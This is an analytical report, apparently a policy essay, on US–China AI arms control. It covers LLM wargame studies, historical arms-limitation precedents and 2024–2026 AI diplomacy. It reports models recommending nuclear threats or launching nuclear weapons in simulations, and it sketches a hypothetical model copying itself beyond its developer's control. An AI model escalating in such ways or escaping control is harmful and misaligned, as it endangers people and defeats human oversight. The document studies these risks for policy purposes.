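The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers. The rate also depended on which country the model was advising. It averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, with China just below the United Kingdom. Jensen and colleagues don't treat the differences between countries as bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

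Touchent (2026) gave nine models a much starker choice in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* Each model advised a country in the last round of a contest over a fictional resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The instructions stressed winning and did not mention civilians or morality.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

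| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Many moves against a nuclear-armed rival | Reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country in a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One final move against a rival unable to retaliate | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

The percentages measure different things, since a long game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. Even so, the range is too wide to describe GPT-5.2 as simply cautious or aggressive. Its behaviour depends heavily on the stakes, the rules and the instructions.

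Language can matter as much as the scenario. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In an even contest, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but five other models launched in most runs in both languages.

To find the cause, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet to reason in Japanese. The model launched in 37% of runs, compared with 93% when told to reason in English. Without the English instruction, it launched in 40%, so adding one sentence more than doubled the rate. Touchent also tested French and Portuguese but not Chinese, so it is still unclear whether American and Chinese officials would get different advice from the same model if each used their own language.

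A model can give different advice when asked the same question again, so an official who asked only once would not know how unstable the answer was. In the benchmark's crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Users can quite easily reduce how much language models escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that five models all tended to escalate in a simulated conflict, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated part of that experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, which played eight countries for 14 simulated days. They scored each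 action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack.

Making the model's output less random cut the average score by 48%. Asking it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. The ten original runs had only about six such attacks (0.08 per country × 8 countries × 10 runs), so the fall to zero is weaker evidence than the change in the average. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a low score could come from skilful diplomacy or from giving in.

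### When leaders take advice from AI

These results concern specific models, and developers have since released newer ones. The results would also be poor evidence of what Xi or Trump would do, because a model has no country to lose and gets its goals from a prompt. The models' behaviour still matters because governments are starting to use such systems for advice. The US and China have both said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence which options those people are shown.

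Few studies compare models with people facing the same choice. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) includes a simulation involving the United States, China and Taiwan. The American side could choose economic measures ranging from sanctions on Communist Party members to a complete halt in exports of chip technology. In the first round, the human participant and one model chose the sanctions, the mildest option. Three models put pressure on allies to limit trade with China, one cut chip exports by 10% and one cut them by half. None of the models chose the complete halt that the American team ordered in Paris. This design allows a direct comparison, but a single human choice is too little to show that models are generally harsher.

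The Heritage Foundation (2026) combined the two methods in Azure Dragon, a study of how a US–China war might turn nuclear. Its team used AI simulations to suggest hypotheses, examined them in an exercise with human players, and then tested the results on a larger scale with more AI simulations. The human stage is a useful check because, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns, AI players can be biased and can confidently invent facts.

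Such advice could also affect an agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a hypothetical case in which two countries sign an arms control treaty and then each use their own AI model to help make decisions. Neither country could verify that the other's model would not recommend a catastrophic escalation, and even an accurate count of chips would not reveal this danger.

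### Were there negotiated ways out?

Payne's models never made a concession in 21 games, even when they were losing badly, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that they expected any concession to ruin their reputation.

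The models may also have refused to concede because of the game's rules. Each side moved without knowing what the other would do, so a model that conceded had no assurance of getting anything in return. Every game also had a winner. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of whether the models would have accepted a trade-style deal.

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing a deal, because a third of its non-crisis scenarios were about whether a country should cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM refused in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE agreed in 59% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused arms control more often than most, so a model that avoids escalation may still advise against an agreement.

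Many of those refusals may reflect the answers the models were given to choose from. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Real negotiators would also set conditions, for example by agreeing to limits only if inspectors could enter the other side's data centres.

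Talking helped in a simpler game, described in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026). In each round, AI agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and a single attack ended the game. War often broke out early, although every agent could gain from restraint. When agents could send public messages, simultaneous attacks were less likely, but one-sided attacks started a larger share of the remaining wars. Messages can provide the reassurance that agents need in a trust game, but they don't remove the temptation to attack first in a prisoner's dilemma.

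Among the exercises with human players, RAND's AGI scenario left room for negotiation, and some players recommended steps towards an understanding with China, but they never had to settle its terms with a Chinese team or check that China was complying. In exercises that RAND held in Europe, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found that international cooperation was necessary to manage AI models that crossed borders, but that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Governments also had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. Their report, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, therefore recommends international arrangements that governments can activate quickly. For Washington and Beijing, that would mean agreeing in advance on whom to call, what evidence to exchange and which projects each side would pause while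 they talked.

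## Historical precedents for threats and for traded limits

Outside wargames, governments have considered or carried out attacks on rivals' nuclear programs, and they have also negotiated limits on weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The great powers agreed to limit battleships in 1922 and nuclear missiles in 1972. Iran has experienced both approaches. Saboteurs damaged its centrifuges, a 2015 deal gave it sanctions relief in return for technical limits on its nuclear program, and American and Israeli aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

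### China's nuclear plants, 1963–64

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb so much that he wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants, as Burr and Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. China could not strike American territory, so the United States held almost all the military leverage, but China was getting closer to a nuclear test each month.

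In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff examined how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Their options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks, and also included incentives such as trade, food aid and membership of international organisations. According to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), the Chiefs found "no guarantee" that force or anything else would work.

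Kennedy looked for partners against China's nuclear program and was willing to give up a planned NATO missile force that Moscow disliked in return for Soviet help. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. Taiwan's security chief proposed a commando raid, but Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. A conventional American air attack would have needed so many flights that the Joint Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

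Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, then made the first comparison of the costs and benefits of an attack. He expected a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America. An attack would delay China's bomb program by perhaps four or five years. The United States might not know where all the plants were, and China could rebuild them underground or retaliate against Taiwan. Johnson thought that other countries might accept an attack on a state flouting a worldwide arms control agreement, but that China would probably test a bomb before such an agreement existed.

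On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China by the United States alone. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss joint action, and China tested its bomb on 16 October. Burr and Richelson think Johnson's strong wish to avoid war with China mattered most in the decision, though he was also facing an election.

American analysts expected China's first nuclear test to use a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. Johnson had believed that a sabotage team could destroy a different plant, at Baotou, but a raid there would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

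Washington also never made a clear public threat. When a senior official suggested hinting at an attack in a speech, Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China prepare and give it a justification for building the bomb. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, want governments to give such warnings.

This case supports the view that governments rarely attack a major rival's programme. The United States held back when China had no nuclear weapons, and it has much more reason to hold back now. But American officials had concluded that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, and their successors might not think the same about superintelligence. In 1964, a delay of four or five years seemed too short to justify the risks, but it would be a very long time in AI.

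After the test, President Johnson used trade controls to keep advanced technology out of China's nuclear programme. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

### Israel's attack on Osirak, 1981

France sold Iraq a research reactor, known as Osirak, in 1975. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. In 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core in France before it could be shipped. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating.

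Many American and Israeli politicians have called the raid a success because Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. He collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made each year: about 1 kg according to the CIA, 2 kg according to Iraq, 4 kg according to France and 8 kg according to Israel. A bomb needs at least 5 kg, so Iraq would have taken between about seven months and five years to make enough, if nobody had noticed.

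Reiter argues that somebody would have noticed an attempt to make plutonium for a bomb. Making enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of heavy, radioactive rods in a building where French technicians worked every day. It would also have used unusual amounts of fuel, which came from France, and the French could have stopped the programme by refusing to send more.

The raid removed that source of leverage. Saddam Hussein freed his leading nuclear physicist from prison and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq worked on enriching uranium, which did not require a French reactor. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings. By 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more.

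Jeremy Tamsett, whose case Reiter tries to rebut, argues that the raid on Osirak worked because it forced Iraq into uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical path but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, reports that Saddam had ordered his scientists to build one in 1979, before the raid.

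The disagreement is mainly about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can observe. There is much less doubt that the raid made the programme harder to see. The Duelfer Report, the American inquiry into Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, also concluded that losing the reactor drove Iraq towards secret enrichment (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

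France could watch how the buyer used French fuel and could stop deliveries, which gave it the same kind of leverage that American chips give Washington. An attack on Chinese data centres would probably make Beijing more determined to do without American chips and to put its next data centres where foreigners could not find them.

### Ratios for battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922 after less than three months of talks, limited each country's total tonnage.

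| Country | Limit on battleships and battlecruisers | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 tons | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 60% |
| France | 175,000 tons | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 33% |

The United States had most of the leverage because it had the money and shipyards to outbuild everyone else, but that leverage was already fading because Congress did not want to pay for the ships. The American delegation therefore offered to scrap 30 ships, including 15 unfinished ones that the United States might never have completed.

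Japan wanted a fleet 70% as strong as the American one. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times as strong. Japan accepted 60% in return for an American and British promise not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without nearby bases, an American fleet would arrive weaker. American codebreakers had also been reading Japan's telegrams, so the American delegation knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if pressed.

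The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, since governments could count battleships without them. Weighing ships was harder than counting them, and Japan later built cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons allowed. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and navies soon began competing to build more of them. A limit on the largest AI training projects might similarly lead developers to run many projects just below the limit.

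A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited the number of cruisers. By then many of Japan's officers saw its lower ratio as a humiliation, and their influence was growing. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Missiles and missile defences, 1972

In January 1964 the United States, which was far ahead in missiles and bombers, proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of each. The Soviet Union refused to be held in second place or to admit the inspectors the United States wanted. The two countries signed a similar agreement in 1972, after a huge Soviet arms buildup.

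The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) lasted two and a half years and produced two agreements in May 1972. One, a five-year interim agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It allowed the United States 1,054 launchers on land and 710 at sea, and the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and 950 at sea. The Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had more bombers and warheads.

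The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. Defences mattered because they encouraged the other side to build more missiles. A country that wants 100 missiles to reach their targets needs to launch 200 if its enemy can shoot down half.

Moscow was adding missiles quickly and Washington was ahead in missile defence technology, so each had leverage that the other wanted to remove. The American leverage was fragile, however, because the missile defence programme had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. Moscow agreed to add fewer missiles than it otherwise would have, and Washington gave up a system that it might have struggled to fund anyway.

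Satellites made SALT I possible because the United States and the Soviet Union could use them to photograph each other's missile silos and submarines without permission. Both countries promised not to interfere with the satellites. The photographs could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, so SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile.

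In 1983 US satellites detected a serious violation: a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty survived until 2002, when the United States withdrew so that it could build defences against countries such as North Korea. The Soviet Union was gone by then, and Russia was much too weak to punish the United States for leaving.

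### Sabotage, sanctions and the Iran deal

The Iranian case is the closest to a trade-style deal on AI, because one side accepted technical limits mainly in exchange for economic benefits.

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin very fast to separate out the form used in reactors and bombs. In about 2009, malicious software called Stuxnet reached the enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but sabotage alone didn't bring Iran to a settlement. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and had about 19,000 by 2013.

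Sanctions put much more pressure on Iran's government. American banking restrictions and a European embargo cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half between 2011 and 2013. Secret talks in Oman helped produce an interim deal in November 2013, and Iran signed the full agreement with the United States, China, Russia and three European countries in July 2015.

| Subject | Before the talks or the deal | Limit under the deal | Length of limit |
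|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% | 3.67%, enough for power stations | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Time needed to make enough material for one bomb | 2–3 months | About a year | At least 10 years |

The deal took about 13,000 centrifuges out of use, 13 times as many as Stuxnet had destroyed, and let inspectors confirm their removal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the declared sites and could track uranium from the mines onwards. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission could order it to open the site within 24 days. The UN could also restore its sanctions quickly, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the move. While the United States remained in the deal, Iran kept to the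 limits on uranium and centrifuges, though it twice slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which some reactors use.

Iran's bargaining position improved between 2005 and 2015, because the refusal of a limited enrichment programme gave it time to build a larger one. In 2005, Iran offered European negotiators a phased plan that began with 3,000 centrifuges, but the United States opposed any enrichment. In 2015, the United States accepted 5,060 centrifuges. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2005 plan would have allowed more centrifuges later and involved weaker inspections.

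The American commitment in the Iran nuclear deal proved less durable than Iran's. President Obama had made the deal without a Senate vote, so President Trump could leave it on his own authority in May 2018. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles, and he expected renewed sanctions to bring better terms. Iran had already shipped out most of its enriched uranium, while the United States could restore sanctions almost at once. Benefits that are easy to withdraw discourage the side receiving them from cheating, but they also make it easy for the side providing them to break its word. China would face the same problem if an AI agreement promised it access to American chips.

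Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed its enrichment plants.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged most of them, but the IAEA could no longer monitor what was left. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

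Force did not end the bargaining either. Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a main reason for starting another war alongside Israel in February 2026, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that by June the two countries were again trading uranium for economic relief. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. They gave themselves 60 days to settle the rest, but the deadline passed with no final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that the two governments were talking again in November.

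### Did rough equality help?

The agreement that lasted longest was also the most equal.

| Agreement | Balance at signing | Limits | In force | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | United States and Britain ahead of Japan | Unequal | 1923–1936 | Japan demanded equality |
| SALT I interim agreement | Near parity | Different mixes of weapons | 1972–1977 | It expired, though both countries kept observing it |
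| ABM Treaty | Near parity | Equal | 1972–2002 | The United States wanted missile defences |
| Iran deal | United States far stronger | Mainly on Iran | 2016–2018 for the United States | Trump expected better terms |

Four agreements are too few to prove a rule, and they differed in more than how equal the rivals were. Effective missile defences were very hard to build, so for many years the ABM Treaty stopped the superpowers from doing something that might not have worked. A list of signed agreements also leaves out equal rivals who never reached one.

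The Soviet refusal in 1964 and acceptance in 1972 are better evidence because the same two countries were discussing similar limits. A country that is behind and catching up has good reason to reject a freeze, as bargaining theory predicts. But reaching parity only partly explains why the Soviets later accepted. Better satellites had also reduced the need for inspectors on Soviet territory, and both governments wanted to save money.

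Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States in the 1922 naval treaty, so an agreement doesn't require equality. But the United States could plausibly have built an even larger lead without the treaty, and Japan got something valuable in return. China might accept a lower limit on AI on similar terms if it believed it would otherwise fall further behind. The fate of the naval treaty suggests that China would ask for equality once it stopped believing this.

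While China needs American chips, Washington can try a bargain like the Iran deal, offering access to chips in exchange for limits on China's AI. If China stops needing them, SALT I, which limited both sides, becomes the better model. Some historical evidence suggests that a deal of this second kind would last longer.

All of these agreements were vulnerable when one side decided it could do better alone. Japan was gaining strength when it left, while the United States left two agreements with much weaker countries. Near parity therefore protects a deal only while the parity lasts, and a breakthrough in AI could end that parity suddenly.

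### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments were the only customers for battleships and nuclear missiles. Private companies build the leading AI systems and sell them to the public, so a president who agreed to a limit would also have to impose it on some of the country's richest firms. Those firms could lobby against the deal or move work abroad.

AI is also harder to count. The work a data centre's chips are doing is as hidden as the warheads were in 1972, and better software can make the same chips more capable without any visible change. Giving up a model is also easier to reverse than scrapping a battleship, because a developer can keep a copy of a forbidden model on a few hard drives.

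Limits are more expensive when a technology has civilian uses. Nuclear power does, so the Iran deal allowed uranium enrichment up to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% normally used in bombs. No comparable threshold separates AI that is useful in a hospital from AI that could help build a superintelligence. A general limit on AI would cost both economies far more than giving up battleships did, so negotiators would probably try to limit only the largest projects.

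The most serious difference may be how quickly AI changes. The SALT I talks took about 30 months, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap between the best American and Chinese models. A limit that seemed strict when talks began might be irrelevant by the time anyone signed it. The naval conference took less than three months, which shows that governments can move faster when they bring a specific offer and limit only a few things they can count. The naval treaty could require two years' notice of withdrawal because a new battleship took longer than that to build. The same notice period in an AI agreement would give a country that wanted to race plenty of time to prepare.

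## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Since 2024, American and Chinese officials have agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, that their governments should talk about AI regularly, and that each should be able to warn the other of serious incidents. They have not yet reached the point of negotiating specific numbers, as the SALT I negotiators did with missile launchers. Neither country has accepted a limit on the size, number or abilities of its AI systems, and neither government has published a signed AI agreement with the other.

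| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | No commitment to stand behind |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both presidents |
| Busan, October 2025 | None; the leaders agreed a trade truce | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan to hold government talks on AI | Officials of both governments |
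| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in nearly the same words |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in major military actions | The American side only |

### Geneva, Lima and Busan

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the meeting as a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI's military uses to politics and trade.

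In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, where both said that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is still the most specific commitment on AI that both governments have made in public. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. The presidents negotiated when and where to announce the policy, but each had his own reasons for adopting it.

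That made the statement easy to agree on, but it also limits its effect. Neither country has to admit inspectors, and AI can still analyse the warnings and draft the options that a president sees before deciding.

In the Busan truce of October 2025, the United States and China exchanged trade concessions but placed no limits on AI. Trump halved a 20% tariff he had imposed over the fentanyl trade. China agreed to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of that year and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three. China also suspended new controls on rare earths for a year, while the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Washington was therefore willing to relax some export controls in return for access to minerals.

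### The Beijing summit and the supposed safety pact

Interest in AI talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the company kept the model from the public but let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use it to strengthen their own systems. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

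After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, confirmed the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue".

The two officials described only a plan to talk, although some news aggregators have called this a signed safety pact. The word "protocol" may have caused the confusion, because diplomats also use it for a type of treaty. Bessent was speaking of something the governments would set up later. In September they announced the creation of the dialogue as a new outcome and did not mention an earlier pact.

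Washington and Beijing can agree more easily to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists than to slow the AI race, because both can pursue the first aim without giving up any of their own AI.

### The September terms

The first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade talks, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and came more than two years after the Geneva meeting.

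After the summit, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both lists describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main differences are the American use of "Super Intelligence" and the date of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

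AI is the seventh of eight items on the list that China's foreign ministry published. The US and Chinese militaries had not finished a memorandum on crisis communication, but they agreed to conclude one "as soon as possible".

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's steps still mattered because working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

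### An incident channel without a trigger

Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident. Berkowitz noted in September that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

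Chinese negotiators apparently knew about these gaps. People involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to work on specific problems in November. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?") suggested starting with a shared definition of "major risk". The governments would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report.

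If an American company found that one of its models had copied itself onto computers outside its control, it might wait several days before telling Washington. Officials might then not know whether any copies had reached China. Warning Beijing would help Chinese companies protect themselves, but it would also reveal a weakness and perhaps how capable the model was. If Beijing already feared an intelligence explosion, it might treat the warning as evidence that it had to act.

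An agreed list of triggers would make such a call more routine and less alarming. If a government later discovered that its rival had not reported a listed incident, it would also know that the rival had broken a rule. Without a list, the rival could say that it had not considered the incident serious.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The proposed military memorandum could reduce this problem if it covered AI incidents and committed both sides to respond within a set time.

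### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but does not explain what the guardrails are. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Because his administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, the remark is weak evidence that they discussed systems far beyond human ability.

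Bessent gave a more specific account in an interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He described the commitment in two ways, saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

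The first version would rule out a drone choosing its own target, while the second would allow it as long as a person had started the operation. "Involved" could also mean anything from studying each target to approving a long list that an AI system had drawn up. Even the stricter version would not limit how either country develops AI, and an outsider could hardly check whether a commander had made a decision or merely accepted an AI system's.

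The Chinese accounts contain neither the guardrails nor the military commitment. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". A longer Chinese-language account by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), adds that Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation. It uses the Chinese term for "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's words, and the ordinary term for AI when reporting Xi's.

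The omission means that China has not publicly made the commitment Bessent described. It does not prove that he was wrong, because governments leave many things out of these summaries. If a Chinese AI system started an attack without human approval, American officials could cite no published Chinese promise except the narrower one on nuclear weapons.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

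Beijing had been less forthcoming. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the US–China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?").

Five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still said the next session was due in November. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen mention a separate meeting of officials, so it is unclear whether the governments kept to their timetable. Washington could argue that the leaders' conversation counted as an exchange, but the presidents could not have settled in a few minutes which incidents to report.

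Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists only trade decisions as deferred to that meeting. In Shenzhen, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could include AI, though neither side has published its contents.

### The trade packages

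The trade items from the 2026 summits have amounts and dates that the AI items lack, but officials had not settled all of them by the end of November.

| Trade item | Terms | Position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts | Better treatment for about $30 billion of goods in each direction | Awaiting final agreement |
| Trade truce | Extension agreed in September | Due to expire in January 2027 |
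| Coal | China to import at least 10 million metric tons in 2027 and 2028 | On the White House's September list |
| Farm products | Larger Chinese purchases | New amount unclear |

The $30 billion is the value of the goods, not the size of the tariff cut. If both countries lowered the tariffs on them by ten percentage points, importers on each side would save about $3 billion a year. A new Board of Trade is handling the cuts. AsiaOne describes the goods as non-strategic, with mostly consumer products entering the United States and some farm commodities among the goods entering China.

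BigGo Finance reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but AsiaOne described its future as still to be settled in Miami. AsiaOne's account is more convincing, because Bessent mentioned no specific trade results and officials had said beforehand that they would not announce any from the Board of Trade. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported the coal purchases.

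### Did either side pay for an AI commitment?

Some signs suggest a link between AI and trade. Officials held the September dialogue as part of the trade talks, and Bessent has worked on both subjects. Each government also announced its AI and trade results together. A Chinese negotiator who wanted lower tariffs would have had a reason to cooperate on AI.

No published term ties the trade benefits to the AI commitments. China does not lose its tariff cuts if it fails to report an AI incident, and the United States does not lose coal sales if it cancels a session of the dialogue. Such a link would be hard to enforce at present, because nobody can say exactly when a country has broken its promise to report incidents, or therefore when the other side should withdraw a trade benefit.

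The AI commitments also require little of either government. Both can hold meetings, receive warnings and endorse human control while building AI as fast as before. Neither had much reason to demand concessions in return, and the order of events suggests that neither did. The dialogue and the channel went ahead while the tariff cuts were unfinished, and the leaders discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit even though Washington had tightened its chip controls three days earlier.

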